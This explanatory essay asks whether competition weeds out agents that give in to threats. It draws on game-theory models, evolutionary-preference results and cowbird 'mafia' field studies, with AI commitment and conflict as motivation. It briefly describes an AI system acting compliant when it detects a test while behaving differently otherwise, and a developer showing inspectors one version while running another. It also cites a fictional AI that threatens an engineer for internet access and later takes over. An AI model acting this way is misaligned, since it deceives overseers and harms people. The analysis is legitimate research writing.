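# Does competitive selection remove agents that give in to threats?

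## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

A threat is an announced intention to harm someone unless that person meets a demand. For example, a diner might tell a restaurant owner that he will post a damning review unless his meal is free. The owner can waive the bill, or charge him and risk the review. Kidnappers and ransomware criminals also use threats. Game theorists and philosophers have long studied them, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now do too, because AI systems may come to make and receive threats. In this literature, an agent is anything that makes choices, such as an animal, a person, a firm or a piece of software. One optimistic idea in AI research is that agents that give in to threats lose resources to agents that refuse, so competition should eventually leave only agents that nobody can coerce.

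The diner is the threatener and the owner is the target. She concedes if she lets him off the bill and refuses if she charges him. If he posts the review after she refuses, he executes the threat. Doing so takes him at least some time, and it no longer gets him a free meal. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) counts executed threats as a failure of cooperation because doing harm also uses the threatener's own resources and sometimes risks retaliation or legal action. Once the owner has refused, both of them would be better off if the diner didn't post the review. He wants her to believe that he would post it anyway, and she wants him to believe, before he makes the threat, that she would refuse.

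An agent is vulnerable to threats if it is disposed to concede to threats that nobody would have made to an agent known to refuse. Suppose diners threaten a restaurant owner to get free meals. They are more likely to do this if they have heard that she gives in, and would not do it if they had heard that she never does, so she loses those meals because of her disposition. But an owner who cleans her kitchen to avoid a city fine is not vulnerable in this sense, because the city announces the fine to every restaurant and a reputation for stubbornness would not have spared her.

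### Threats, offers and plain force

The owner also makes the diner a conditional proposal, that he eats if he pays, but hers is an offer and his is a threat. Most philosophical accounts since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay distinguish the two by comparing the target's situation under the proposal with a baseline, roughly the situation before anyone proposed anything (*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*). A threat makes the target worse off than the baseline and an offer does not. Choosing the baseline can be difficult. Harry Frankfurt objected to using the normal course of events, giving the example of a merchant who raises his prices (*Coercion*, course handout, 2026). The customers are worse off than they were, but the merchant has only made them a poorer offer.

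The payoffs alone do not distinguish a threat from a trade either. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when threats are feasible, points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over the gains from trade, since the two sides are negotiating what the target will give up to avoid an outcome that both dislike. The essay instead relies on a "default option", meaning what an agent would have done if it were simply pursuing its own ends. On that test, the diner's review is a threat if he would otherwise have gone home and written nothing. If he found a hair in the soup and was going to write the review anyway, his offer to withhold it in return for a free meal looks more like a trade. The essay acknowledges that the line is blurred.

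The practical difference between conceding to a threat and striking a bargain is clearer, and the optimistic argument depends on it. Others have a reason to threaten an agent that concedes and to trade with one that strikes good bargains.

A disposition to refuse threats does not protect an agent against plain force, because a thief who empties the till does not need the owner to agree to anything. States use both threats and force to enforce the law, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists direct force alongside the punishment of lawbreakers. Even if competition removed every agent that concedes to threats, the survivors could still lose what they have to anyone strong enough to take it.

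### A small threat game

A game with fixed numbers makes the argument easier to check. Both sides start at 0. The threatener loses t = 0.5 by making a threat, because doing so takes preparation or is awkward. If the target concedes, the target loses c = 2 and the threatener gains g = 2. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat with probability e, in which case the target loses d = 10 and the threatener loses k = 1.

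| What happens | Target's payoff | Threatener's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, target concedes | −c = −2 | g − t = 1.5 |
| Threat, target refuses, threatener lets it drop | 0 | −t = −0.5 |
| Threat, target refuses, threatener executes | −d = −10 | −t − k = −1.5 |

In the restaurant example, 2 is the price of the meal, 10 is the business lost to a bad review and 1 is the diner's wasted evening. The proportions are close to those of an example in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, in which Alice demands $1,000 from Bob for not pressing a button that would destroy all of his $10,000 and cost her $500. In units of $500, Alice demands 2 and would pay 1 to carry out the threat, which would cost Bob 20. The game here halves the harm and adds the cost of issuing the threat, which the essay leaves out for simplicity.

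Most of what follows depends on two quantities that have no fixed value. One is e. A threatener who cared only about the present encounter would never carry out the threat, since doing so would leave him with −1.5 instead of −0.5, and a target who knew this could refuse without risk. So e is above zero only when something else makes him do it. He may want a reputation for ruthlessness that makes his later threats more credible, he may dislike the target enough to enjoy the harm, or he may have made a commitment, a binding choice of future behaviour made before the other side acts. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call an agent committed when it either cannot go back on its course or would be much worse off if it did, and they warn that AI systems may be unusually good at making commitments. The ability that lets a system keep a promise also lets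 it make threats that others believe.

The other quantity is r, the share of threateners who recognise a refuser and leave it alone. It measures observability, or how well threateners can tell in advance what a target would do. If r = 0, threateners approach refusers and conceders alike, so a disposition to refuse deters nobody. If r = 1, refusers are never threatened. A public policy of refusing, a long record of refusals, or computer code that the threatener can read might raise r.

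This treatment of r hides a difficulty, because a threatener can recognise a refuser and still threaten it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* takes the extreme case of two agents that can simulate each other perfectly. Two outcomes seem equally plausible at first sight: the target refuses, and the threatener foresees this and makes no threat; or the threatener commits to carrying out its threat, and the target foresees this and concedes. The essay finds no obvious solution. In the game, r counts only the threateners who foresee the refusal and hold back because of it.

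### Selection and learning

Selection is a change in how common a disposition is because its bearers survive, are copied or gain resources at different rates. Suppose restaurants whose owners give in to threats go out of business a little more often, and newcomers copy the habits of the owners who are still open. Giving in then becomes rarer, even though no owner changes her mind. Learning is a change in one agent's behaviour in response to its own experience, as when an owner gives in to a threat by handing out a few free meals, sees what they cost her and resolves never to do it again. An agent has to survive an experience to learn from it, but selection can work even on agents that understand nothing of what is happening to them. Dispositions can also become more or less common by chance, through accidents and copying errors unrelated to payoffs, which biologists call drift.

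The standard model of selection is replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share of the population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. Let x be the share of conceders, u their average payoff and v the average payoff of refusers. The population average is xu + (1 − x)v, and conceders exceed it by (1 − x)(u − v). So

rate of change of x = x × (1 − x) × (u − v).

The case most favourable to the optimist has r = 1 and one threat to each conceder per period, which gives u = −2 and v = 0. When half the population concedes, x falls at a rate of 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 per period. When only one agent in a hundred concedes, it falls at a rate of about 0.02. The length of a period in months or years depends on how quickly a difference in payoff turns into a difference in survival or copying, which the equation does not specify. The equation also does not specify which disposition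 ought to win, and conceders spread if u is greater than v.

The model also assumes that the population is large, that copying is faithful, and that every agent either always concedes or always refuses. Real agents may refuse small threats and concede to large ones.

At least four things could select among AI systems. In training, developers adjust a model's internal numbers step by step so that it scores better on some objective, a procedure called gradient descent. Hammond and colleagues describe this as a selection pressure but also liken it to the growth of a single organism. On the definitions above, adjusting one model is learning, and training becomes selection when a developer trains several versions and keeps the best. Developers also select when they decide which models to release, copy and build upon. Markets select when customers and firms adopt one system and drop another, and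 regulators can ban a system. Conflict would select more directly, because an agent that hands over its money or computing power has less left to run copies of itself.

These selectors do not all reward the same thing. A customer who picks an assistant for its programming skill exerts no pressure on how it responds to threats, unless its concessions raise what the customer pays.

A population's starting makeup can also matter. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which language models played a repeated cooperation game over several generations, and later agents could inherit the strategies of successful earlier ones. Populations built on Claude kept cooperation at around 80 to 90 per cent. Those built on GPT-4 began near 70 per cent and declined, and those built on Gemini were often below 60. The models are old by now and the game contained no threats,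 so the specific figures are of little use here, but cooperation levels differed between the populations even though all three had the same inheritance rules.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the optimistic argument runs as follows.

1. Over their encounters with threateners, agents that concede lose more than agents that refuse.
2. Threats are frequent enough and costly enough for that loss to affect which agents survive, prosper or serve as patterns for others.
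3. The disposition to refuse passes on, by copying or by learning.
4. All this happens before the high-stakes cases arrive.
5. Agents that have come to refuse familiar threats also refuse new kinds of threat.

Therefore the agents that face high-stakes threats will be agents that refuse them, and threateners who know this will seldom bother to make any.

The argument needs every one of these. Someone who gave each premise four chances in five, and treated them as independent, would give all five together only about one chance in three. (The conclusion might still be true for some other reason.)

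DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, doubts a closely related argument and finds no clear selection pressure towards the decision theories that are supposed to make agents hard to exploit. A commenter on the essay, interstice, was more optimistic, arguing that agents without such a theory will either bind themselves in advance to act as if they had it or end up with fewer resources than agents that do have it. Allan Dafoe's "Super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" is a similar idea that depends more on ability than on competition. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or above the human level. According to a note in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, the hypothesis is that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely good at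 cooperating with other advanced AI. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, argues that even very capable systems may fail to avoid very damaging conflicts, for instance because each commits itself before it knows what the other has committed to.

The game does not guarantee that conceders lose more than refusers, though this is the premise most easily taken for granted. An agent loses 2 when it concedes and 10 when a threat against it is carried out. The 2 may well be too low, since *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that a target which pays a demand for $10,000 may lose far more than that once others hear of it. But a refuser makes up its losses only when it meets threateners who recognise it as a refuser or do not follow through, so whether conceders lose more depends on r and e.

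How strongly selection acts against conceding depends on how often threats occur, which is an empirical question. Extortion is somewhat rare among people, and the same essay suggests that legal prosecution and other means of retaliation may be a main reason. If one dealing in a thousand brought a threat, conceding would reduce an agent's average payoff by 0.002 per dealing, and a slight advantage in price or speed would outweigh that loss. AI may make threats more common. Hammond and colleagues expect that if the ability to attack computer systems grows faster than the ability to defend them, coercion could become cheaper and more widespread. Selection against conceding would then be stronger, but only because threats had more victims.

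Copying seems easy for software because a developer can duplicate a model exactly, but an exact copy preserves a tendency to give in as faithfully as a tendency to refuse. Hammond and colleagues distinguish competitive pressure from selection pressure, because rivals can compete fiercely even where nothing adapts. A firm that pays a ransom and goes bankrupt has lost the competition, but whether firms in general become less willing to pay depends on who replaces it and what the replacement copies.

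The doubters' main objection is about timing. Clifton describes a scenario in which early AGI systems can start destructive conflicts well before they can inspect an opponent's workings, redesign themselves or foresee disputes. DiGiovanni adds that a system can gain enough power to enter a high-stakes bargain without being a superb bargainer. But AI systems can change much faster than animals because their developers can retrain them or rewrite their components, and Hammond and colleagues see none of the limits that slow biological evolution. This speed supports the optimists' case only if the systems meet enough threats to adapt to before they enter high-stakes bargains.

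The claim would also have to extend from familiar threats to new ones. According to DiGiovanni, competition rewards agents for having dispositions that lead others who observe them to treat them better. It does not follow that competition rewards the same conduct where nobody could have observed the disposition beforehand. Two cases in *Factors of extortion scenarios* illustrate the difference. When terrorists demand a ransom for a captured journalist, other groups are watching, so a government has good reason to refuse in order to deter them. In the second case, which is fictional, an AI system threatens to kill an engineer if he refuses to connect it to the internet and it later takes over by some other route. That threat is made only once, and hardly anyone would see the engineer refuse. A habit of refusing that developed in response to ransom demands might carry over to the engineer's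 case, but nothing in his case would have rewarded it.

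## When does refusing a threat pay better than conceding?

The first premise of the optimistic argument is that conceders lose more than refusers. Whether that is true depends on e and r.

Suppose one restaurant owner always concedes, another always refuses, and both meet threateners equally often. Every threatener who meets the conceder makes his threat and gets what he wants, so she loses c each time. Of the threateners who meet the refuser, a share r recognise her and leave her alone. The rest, a share of 1 − r, threaten her. When she refuses, they carry out the threat with probability e, which costs her d. Her average loss for each threatener she meets is therefore e(1 − r)d, and she does better than the conceder only if

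e(1 − r)d < c.

With c = 2 and d = 10, this becomes e(1 − r) < 0.2. Refusing is better than conceding if fewer than one in five of the threateners she meets end up harming her.

If threateners always carry out their threats (e = 1), refusing is better than conceding only when more than 80 per cent of them recognise a refuser and hold back. If 90 per cent do, a conceder who meets ten threateners loses 20 in free meals, while a refuser loses 10, because nine leave her alone and one carries out the threat. If threateners carry out only one refused threat in ten (e = 0.1), a refuser loses 1 per threatener on average even when nobody recognises her, which is still less than the 2 a conceder loses.

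| Chance that a refused threat is carried out (e) | Average loss of a refuser whom nobody recognises | Share of threateners who must hold back (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | more than 80% |
| 0.5 | 5 | more than 60% |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | more than 20% |
| 0.1 | 1 | none |

These figures are illustrative, not estimates of how often real threateners follow through. The required r depends on e and on the ratio of c to d. In the Alice and Bob example in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, the harm is ten times the demand instead of five, so if execution is certain, more than 90 per cent of threateners would have to hold back. Threateners also choose how much to demand. If e = 1 and r = 0.5, an agent that refuses loses 5 per threatener on average, so conceding is better whenever the demand is below 5.

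The condition compares the dispositions to refuse and to concede over many encounters. Even when it holds, refusing may be the worse reply to a threat that has already been made. If a diner has made his threat and is certain to post his review if the owner refuses, she loses 2 by conceding and 10 by refusing, whatever r is. In that case, the refuser's whole advantage comes from receiving fewer threats.

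### Deterrence as a public good

Refusals can deter threateners even when r = 0, but then they protect conceders as much as refusers, because a threatener who cannot tell owners apart can only respond to the share who concede. If that share is x and he always carries out his threats, he gains 1.5 from each conceder and loses 1.5 on each refuser, an average of 3x − 1.5 per threat. He gains on average only if more than half of the owners concede.

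Suppose 51 owners out of 100 concede, so that a threat earns 0.03 on average. If two of them became refusers, a threat would lose 0.03 on average, the threateners would have no reason to continue, and all 100 owners would be free of threats. Economists call such a benefit a public good, because nobody can exclude people who did not contribute to it. Only the refusers contribute, and as long as the threats continue, each of them loses 10 where a conceder loses 2. Conceders therefore spread under replicator dynamics, which makes threats even more profitable. If conceders start below half, nobody makes threats and the two types do equally well, so selection favors neither.

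When r is higher, the refuser keeps more of the benefit of refusing, because threateners who recognise her target someone else. If e is low enough, refusing a threat leaves her better off than conceding even without this benefit.

Punishing people who take more than their share raises a similar problem, since the punisher loses by it while others benefit from the better behaviour that follows. *Reward and punishment* (Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak, 2001) modelled this with simplified public-goods games in which agents adapt by learning or imitation. Neither punishment nor reward led to prosocial behaviour on its own, but both could work once agents had reputations. The same result holds for the ultimatum game, a special case of these games.

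### The ultimatum game with and without reputation

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. A low offer works rather like a threat with e = 1, because the rules guarantee that a responder who refuses the small share loses it. *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) reports that in experiments in many countries, most proposers offer 40 to 50 per cent of the sum and about half of responders reject offers below 30 per cent.

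They asked whether selection could produce such stubborn responders, and began with a simplified version with only two possible offers, a high one h and a low one l, both less than half of the sum. Each player is equally likely to take either role. "Reasonable" players offer l and accept anything, while "fair" players offer h and reject l. A third type, here called soft, offers h but would accept l. Under replicator dynamics, any mixture of the three ends with only reasonable players. A fair population cannot last, because soft players do just as well while nobody offers l, and once drift has made soft players common, offering l earns more than offering h. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* likewise finds that responders evolve to accept every positive offer when selection acts alone and nobody can make commitments.

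Nowak and his co-authors then suppose that other players may learn that a responder is willing to accept l. Players who would otherwise offer her h then lower their average offer by an amount a. Among players who offer h, fair players now do better than soft ones, however small a is. Between fair and reasonable players, the outcome depends on the starting mix. Reasonable players take over only if their initial share is above 1 − h + a, which is 70 per cent when h = 0.4 and a = 0.1. With random mutation, the fair type replaces the reasonable one in the long run.

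A tiny amount of information has this large effect because fair players lose almost nothing by rejecting low offers when everyone around them offers h, since they seldom receive a low one. Restaurant owners are in a worse position as long as threateners keep trying, and a small r helps them little if e = 1.

Nowak and colleagues also simulated 100 players who could choose any offer and any minimum demand. In each generation, every player took part in about 50 rounds in each role, and players left offspring in proportion to their winnings. The offspring copied their parent's strategy with small errors. When players learned nothing about past deals, average offers and demands settled close to zero. The larger the share of players who learned of each accepted deal, the closer both averages came to half of the sum.

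The even split depends partly on a restriction in the model, which does not allow a responder to demand more than she would keep for herself as proposer. Without this restriction, proposers who know exactly what each responder will accept end up offering her nearly everything. Perfect observability then shifts bargaining power from the proposer to the stubborn responder.

Refusal also hurts the refuser less, relative to the other player, in this game than in the threat game. A responder who turns down a fifth of the sum loses that fifth, while the proposer loses the other four fifths. In the threat game, an owner who refuses loses 10 if the diner posts his review, and the diner loses only 1. The simulations are good evidence that reputation can reverse the direction of selection, but because of this difference they do not show how much reputation a target of serious threats would need.

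Fairness may also evolve without reputation. In *Emergent Dynamics of Fairness in the Spatial Coevolution of Proposer and Responder*, Suzuki, Okamoto and Arita (2015) placed a species of proposers and a species of responders on a two-dimensional grid and varied how strongly payoffs affected reproduction. Weaker selection generally favoured fairer strategies. The simulations by Nowak and his co-authors point to a possible reason. Even without reputation, their offers stayed slightly above zero, because mutation kept some demanding responders in the population and the best offer to a mixed population is a little above the minimum. Weak selection would probably leave more of these responders.

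If that is the mechanism, it gives little support to the optimistic argument, which relies on strong competition. The demanding responders still lose money each time they reject an offer, and they survive because competition is too weak to remove them.

### Preferences that others can see

The models so far treat an agent as if someone had programmed it to concede or refuse. Economists also use the indirect evolutionary approach, in which agents do whatever they most prefer while selection acts on their material payoffs. The action an agent prefers may not maximize its material payoff. An owner may hate being bullied so much that she would rather lose 10 than hand over a meal worth 2, and she then loses the full 10 whenever a diner carries out his threat. The question is whether selection removes this preference.

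Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved that in almost every game, and for almost every family of distortions of a player's payoffs, some degree of distortion benefits the player. Competitive selection, meaning any process in which types with higher payoffs grow faster, will therefore usually fail to produce a population of pure payoff maximisers.

Their argument separates two effects of a small distortion. First, it moves the player away from her best choice, but near a maximum, small mistakes reduce her payoff very little. A distortion of size 0.1 causes a loss of the order of 0.1 squared, or 0.01. Second, it changes how her opponents behave towards her, and the effect of this on her payoff is generally of the order of 0.1. If a small distortion in one direction hurts her, one in the opposite direction helps. The useful distortion therefore need not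 be stubbornness, and in some games it might be a taste for giving way.

The theorem also assumes that players choose from a continuous range of actions and can see one another's preferences perfectly. The threat game fits the first assumption poorly, because the owner can only concede or refuse. Once a threat with e = 1 has arrived, refusing leaves her 8 worse off than conceding. A distaste for conceding changes her choice only if it is worth more than 8, so a distaste worth 1 gives a threatener no reason to treat her differently. The theorem fits haggling over the size of a demand better.

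The assumption that agents can see each other's preferences matters more. In *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) studied populations in which nobody can observe anyone else's type. If the population interacts in many separate subgroups, preferences for one's own material payoff are stable against small invasions in essentially any standard setting. In a large set of settings, selection leads to them from any starting point. An agent with such preferences concedes whenever a threat is credible enough that it expects to lose more than c by refusing. In the restaurant example, a hidden hatred of being bullied only loses the owner money, unless e is below 0.2, when an owner who cares only about money also refuses.

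Results for imperfect observation differ from game to game. Heifetz and his co-authors worked through one example in which players see each other's preferences with some noise, and payoff maximisation still did not take over. *Evolution of fairness in the divide-a-lottery game* (Kim and Lee, 2023) studies a game in which two players bid for shares of a prize of uncertain size, and both get nothing if their bids add up to more than the prize. Players who dislike unequal shares bid less, reach agreement more often and do better than players who maximise their payoffs. This result no longer holds if players are even slightly uncertain about their opponent's type, although a simulation by the same researchers gave a contrasting result.

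Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) built the standard model for the cases in between. Each player sees the opponent's preferences with probability p, and otherwise knows only how common each preference is in the population. If p = 0, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, where neither player can gain by changing only their own action. If p = 1, a stable outcome must be efficient, because newcomers can undermine an inefficient one by recognising and cooperating with each other while behaving like the incumbents towards everyone else (the "secret handshake").

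Their players all come from one population, whereas threateners and targets have different roles. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) extends the model to separate populations, one for each role. With p = 1, a stable outcome must be Pareto-efficient, which means that no alternative makes one side better off without making the other worse off. In the threat game this excludes executed threats, since both sides would be better off if no threat had been made. It does not exclude concessions, because the threatener gets 1.5 when the target concedes and would get less without the threat.

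Another of their results is that, with two populations, a Pareto-efficient outcome is stable at every level of observability if each side would lose by changing its own action alone. Suppose the threatener can either make a threat that he is certain to carry out or make none. If he threatens and the target concedes, the threatener would drop from 1.5 to 0 by making no threat, and the target would drop from −2 to −10 by refusing. Universal conceding therefore meets the theorem's conditions, and it can persist even where everyone can read everyone else's preferences.

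This does not contradict the condition e(1 − r)d < c, because r includes only threateners who hold back. If every threatener would rather threaten a known refuser than leave her alone, r is 0 even with perfect observation. A few refusers who enter such a population lose far more than the conceders in it.

The quality of the information matters separately from how many agents have it. Dekel et al. had found that a small chance of learning an opponent's preferences exactly can unsettle an otherwise stable outcome. *A note on “Evolution of Preferences”* (Pardo, 2017) showed that an almost uninformative signal cannot do this, however often players receive it, provided that each side would strictly lose by departing from the outcome. A few threateners who can read a target's code might therefore affect selection more than a very weak signal that reaches all threateners.

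All these theorems also rest on an assumption about behaviour. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton object in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* that models of this type typically assume agents always play a Nash equilibrium given their preferences, which artificially restricts the strategies open to them. A program could follow some other rule, such as refusing every demand that arrives with a deadline.

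### What could reveal an AI system's disposition, and what could fake it

Inspection would be the most direct way to learn what an AI system has committed to. Clifton suggests that an AGI could copy itself and let the other side examine the copy until it understood the system's commitments. Unrestricted inspection might also expose the system's weaknesses, so he describes a version where both sides make copies, the copies inspect one another, and each reports back only what the two parties need to reach a bargain.

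Where systems can easily prove how they respond to threats, conceders may find it hard to stay hidden. Clifton points to economic models in which everyone discloses simply because verifiable disclosure is possible. Refusers would gain by proving that they refuse, and a threatener could then guess that a system that offered no proof was a conceder.

However, it may be hard to prove that a system is willing to fight. Its willingness could depend on so many factors that only a simulation requiring a lot of computation would reveal it, and a developer who spends time on a more transparent design may fall behind a rival who does not.

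Identical copies also spread information, because a threatener who has dealt with one copy has learned a good deal about the rest, at least for similar situations. This raises r if the copies refuse, but if they concede, he learns from one success that he can try the same threat on thousands of them.

A developer that runs many copies of an agent also receives more of the benefit of deterrence. Suppose one developer runs 60 of the 100 targets in the earlier example, with e = 1 and r = 0. If it makes all 60 refuse, at most 40 per cent of targets concede, and a threatener loses at least 0.3 per threat on average. Threateners who respond to payoffs would stop, and the developer would receive a large part of the benefit that, for a single restaurant owner, goes to her neighbours.

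*Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) gives this idea some formal support. In its model, agents cannot see one another's preferences but may meet their own kind more often than by chance. Selection then favours agents who are partly selfish and partly moral, in the sense of doing what would be right if everyone else did the same. An owner with enough of that morality would refuse, because universal refusal would end the threats. The parallel is loose, though, because the model's agents play against each other, while copies that face threats only share the same threateners.

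Using a public record of past behaviour doesn't require access to an agent's code, but the record is only as reliable as the reporting behind it. In the ultimatum simulations, low demands were a disadvantage because news of accepted deals spread. A target that concedes to a threat has good reason to hide it, so a record may include refusals but omit concessions.

Other signals are open to fakery as well. A company can announce that its systems never give in to threats and instruct them to pay small demands quietly. A system might refuse whenever it detects a test and concede when the threat is real, or its developer might submit one version for inspection and run another. Suppose a share m of threateners mistake a conceder for a refuser and leave her alone. Her average loss falls to (1 − m)c, and refusing pays only if

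e(1 − r)d < (1 − m)c.

With e = 1 and r = 0.9, a refuser loses 1 per threatener on average. A conceder who convinces more than half of the threateners that she is a refuser loses less, and threateners never carry out a threat against her. If threateners notice that such bluffs are common, they will also stop trusting the signals of real refusers, and r will fall.

Better inspection would also help threateners, because a target that can read a threatener's code can see that he will carry out his threat. Clifton warns that more credible commitments could lead agents to commit to carrying out threats more often, which could increase the total losses from conflict. In the game, suppose better inspection raises r from 0 to 0.5 and e from 0.1 to 1. Half of the threateners now leave a refuser alone, but her average loss per threatener still rises from 1 to 5, and conceding becomes the better policy.

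## Can selection favour agents that give in?

In the threat game, conceding is the better policy when threateners usually carry out their threats and seldom avoid threatening agents that refuse. Some wild birds may be in this position. Cuckoos and cowbirds are brood parasites, which lay their eggs in the nests of other species and leave these hosts to raise the young. Some hosts throw the foreign eggs out, but many keep them, even eggs that look nothing like their own, and raise fewer of their own chicks as a result.

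In 1979 the biologist Amotz Zahavi suggested that these hosts give in under pressure. A parasite might return to the nest, find its egg gone and destroy what is left. A host that kept the egg could then leave more offspring than one that ejected it. Biologists call this the mafia hypothesis, and it doesn't require any bird to understand the arrangement. This is a threat only in a loose sense, because the parasite announces nothing, but keeping the egg corresponds to conceding, ejecting it to refusing, and wrecking the nest to carrying out the threat.

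### Tests in the field

In 1995 Soler and three co-authors published a test on great spotted cuckoos, which lay their eggs in magpies' nests. As the National Wildlife Federation's *Bullies of the Bird World* recounts, Soler removed the cuckoo eggs from some nests and returned several days later. Something had destroyed more than half of the nests, and several others held smashed eggs or injured chicks. Cuckoos were the obvious suspects, but nobody had yet shown by experiment that they did the damage.

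Hoover and Robinson (2007), in *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance*, set out to show this for brown-headed cowbirds. The hosts were prothonotary warblers, small hole-nesting songbirds, in the swamp forests of southern Illinois. The researchers put the nest boxes on greased poles to keep other predators away. In earlier years, nearly all such nests had succeeded when researchers left the cowbird eggs alone, but when they removed the eggs from 50 nests in 2002, only 60 per cent of those nests succeeded. They therefore compared five groups of nests from 2003 to 2006. An entrance 44 mm wide let cowbirds in, and one 32 mm wide kept them out without hindering the warblers.

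| Cowbird egg | Could cowbirds get in? | Nests | Share destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers removed it | Yes | 46 | 56% |
| Cowbirds laid none | Yes | 72 | 20% |
| Researchers left it | Yes | 32 | 6% |
| Researchers removed it | Not after incubation began | 16 | 0% |
| Cowbirds laid none | Never | 16 | 0% |

Cowbirds almost certainly wrecked the nests. The researchers did not see them do it, but no nest whose entrance had been narrowed to keep cowbirds out was harmed. The warblers are unlikely to have wrecked their own clutches after the disturbance, because they could have done that behind a narrow entrance too. Where cowbirds could get in, nests that had lost the cowbird egg produced 60 per cent fewer young warblers than nests that kept it.

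Hoover and Robinson manipulated only one nest per pair, and a warbler that loses a nest can build another, so the loss over a whole season might be smaller. But a warbler that refuses will usually face the same demand again. Hoover and Robinson followed 20 females that nested again, and cowbirds laid in 85 per cent of the new nests, compared with 36 per cent of other nests in the same period.

These warblers normally keep cowbird eggs, and the researchers removed the eggs themselves. The experiment therefore measured the loss a rare refuser would suffer in a population of conceders, which determines whether refusing could spread in that population. In the threat game, r is 0 because a cowbird lays before it can know what a particular host will do. If losing the whole brood counts as d = 1 and e is about 0.56, then, ignoring second nests, ejecting the egg benefits the host only when keeping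 it would mean losing more than 56 per cent of the brood. Hoover and Robinson accordingly expect retaliation to have little effect on hosts that lose nearly all their own young when they accept the egg.

Retaliation can't explain why cowbirds destroyed 20 per cent of unparasitised nests, because those warblers had no cowbird eggs to reject. Biologists call this behaviour farming. A parasite that finds a nest too late to lay in it destroys the clutch, and the host has to start again. Hoover and Robinson attribute the difference between 20 and 56 per cent to retaliation, but some of it might still be farming if cowbirds check nests where they have already laid more often than other nests.

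Evidence from another host, the dark-eyed junco, is less favourable to the hypothesis. In *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis*, Turner, Hauber and Reichard (2022) examined junco nest records from a research station in Virginia, where researchers had sometimes removed cowbird eggs. The 116 nests from which the egg was removed were more successful than the 46 that kept it, and did not differ significantly from 1,539 nests in which cowbirds had never laid. If these cowbirds had retaliated regularly, the nests from which the egg was removed should have done worse.

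Unlike the warblers, though, the juncos saved so little by accepting a cowbird egg that retaliation could hardly have made accepting worthwhile. Only 5 of the 46 nests that kept a cowbird egg fledged even one junco. Cowbirds had also reached the area only in the 1960s. The Virginia records are good evidence that retaliation is not a general habit of cowbirds, but they do not undermine the Illinois result. Turner and colleagues knew of no experiment that had documented retaliation against any cowbird host other than the warblers.

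Most hosts probably accept foreign eggs for other reasons. They may not have had time to evolve a defence, an explanation biologists call evolutionary lag. *Cuckoos and cowbirds versus hosts*, a conference lecture abstract, supports this explanation by noting that species that cowbirds have long parasitised reject foreign eggs more strongly than new hosts do. Ejecting an egg can also harm the host even if the parasite doesn't retaliate. Baltimore orioles, for example, often damage their own eggs in the attempt.

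### Models in which refusers disappear

Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen (2014), in *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites*, asked how retaliation could evolve when it cannot save the egg that the host has already thrown out. Their simplest model has three types of host. Accepters keep the first egg, rejecters never keep one, and conditional accepters throw out the first egg but give in once a parasite has destroyed the nest and laid again. After a rejection, some parasites retaliate and return to the same host, while others move on to a new one.

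Retaliating may take effort, so suppose a retaliator can lay three eggs in a season and other parasites can lay four. If half of the hosts are accepters and half are conditional accepters, a parasite that never retaliates has two of its four eggs accepted. A retaliator also has two accepted. An accepter takes its first egg, and a conditional accepter ejects its second but takes its third in a new nest after the retaliation. Retaliators do better than other parasites if fewer than half of the hosts accept at once, and worse if more than half do.

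This produces a cycle. While retaliators are rare, hosts benefit from ejecting the first egg, so conditional accepters spread. Retaliation then benefits parasites, so retaliators spread. Once retaliators are common, hosts do better to accept at once, and once most hosts do that, parasites that never retaliate take over again. The model has an equilibrium, but any small disturbance drives the populations away from it.

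This cycle doesn't include rejecters, who never give in. Abou Chakra and colleagues drop them because they never do better than conditional accepters and do worse whenever any parasite retaliates. If every host were a rejecter, neither type of parasite could reproduce, but a host that gave in after losing a nest would still leave more young than its neighbours. Here, as among restaurant owners when r = 0, the whole population would benefit if everyone refused, but an individual does worse by refusing.

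In a larger simulation, parasites could also vary how many eggs they laid in a nest, and hosts could vary how many they tolerated. Most parasites evolved to lay only one, since a host that tolerates several eggs also tolerates one. Selection on the parasites therefore kept their demands small, so a host lost less by giving in.

Hauber (2014), in *Mafia or Farmer?*, reached the opposite conclusion about hosts. In his model, accepting is never better for a host than rejecting, however often parasites retaliate. Hosts whose nests are destroyed always nest again, without penalty, and face only the usual risk of meeting a parasite. If they meet one, they accept its egg. A punished host therefore does at least as well as if it had accepted the first egg. In the threat game, this would mean that d is no greater than c, so refusing would be the better strategy for any e and r.

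Abou Chakra and colleagues instead assume that laying a new clutch reduces the host's fitness and that the retaliator always comes back. The warblers' rate of 85 per cent fits their assumption better than Hauber's, at least in that forest, though a species with a long breeding season and few parasites might fit his. In *Coevolutionary interactions between farmers and mafia induce host acceptance*, Abou Chakra, Hilbe and Traulsen (2016) later added farming parasites to their model and found that farming and retaliating parasites together can lead hosts to accept parasitic eggs.

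Biologists have also applied the idea to disease. *An offer you cannot refuse* models a host that refuses by activating its immune system and a pathogen that retaliates by becoming more virulent. There is little evidence so far that parasites other than birds behave like this.

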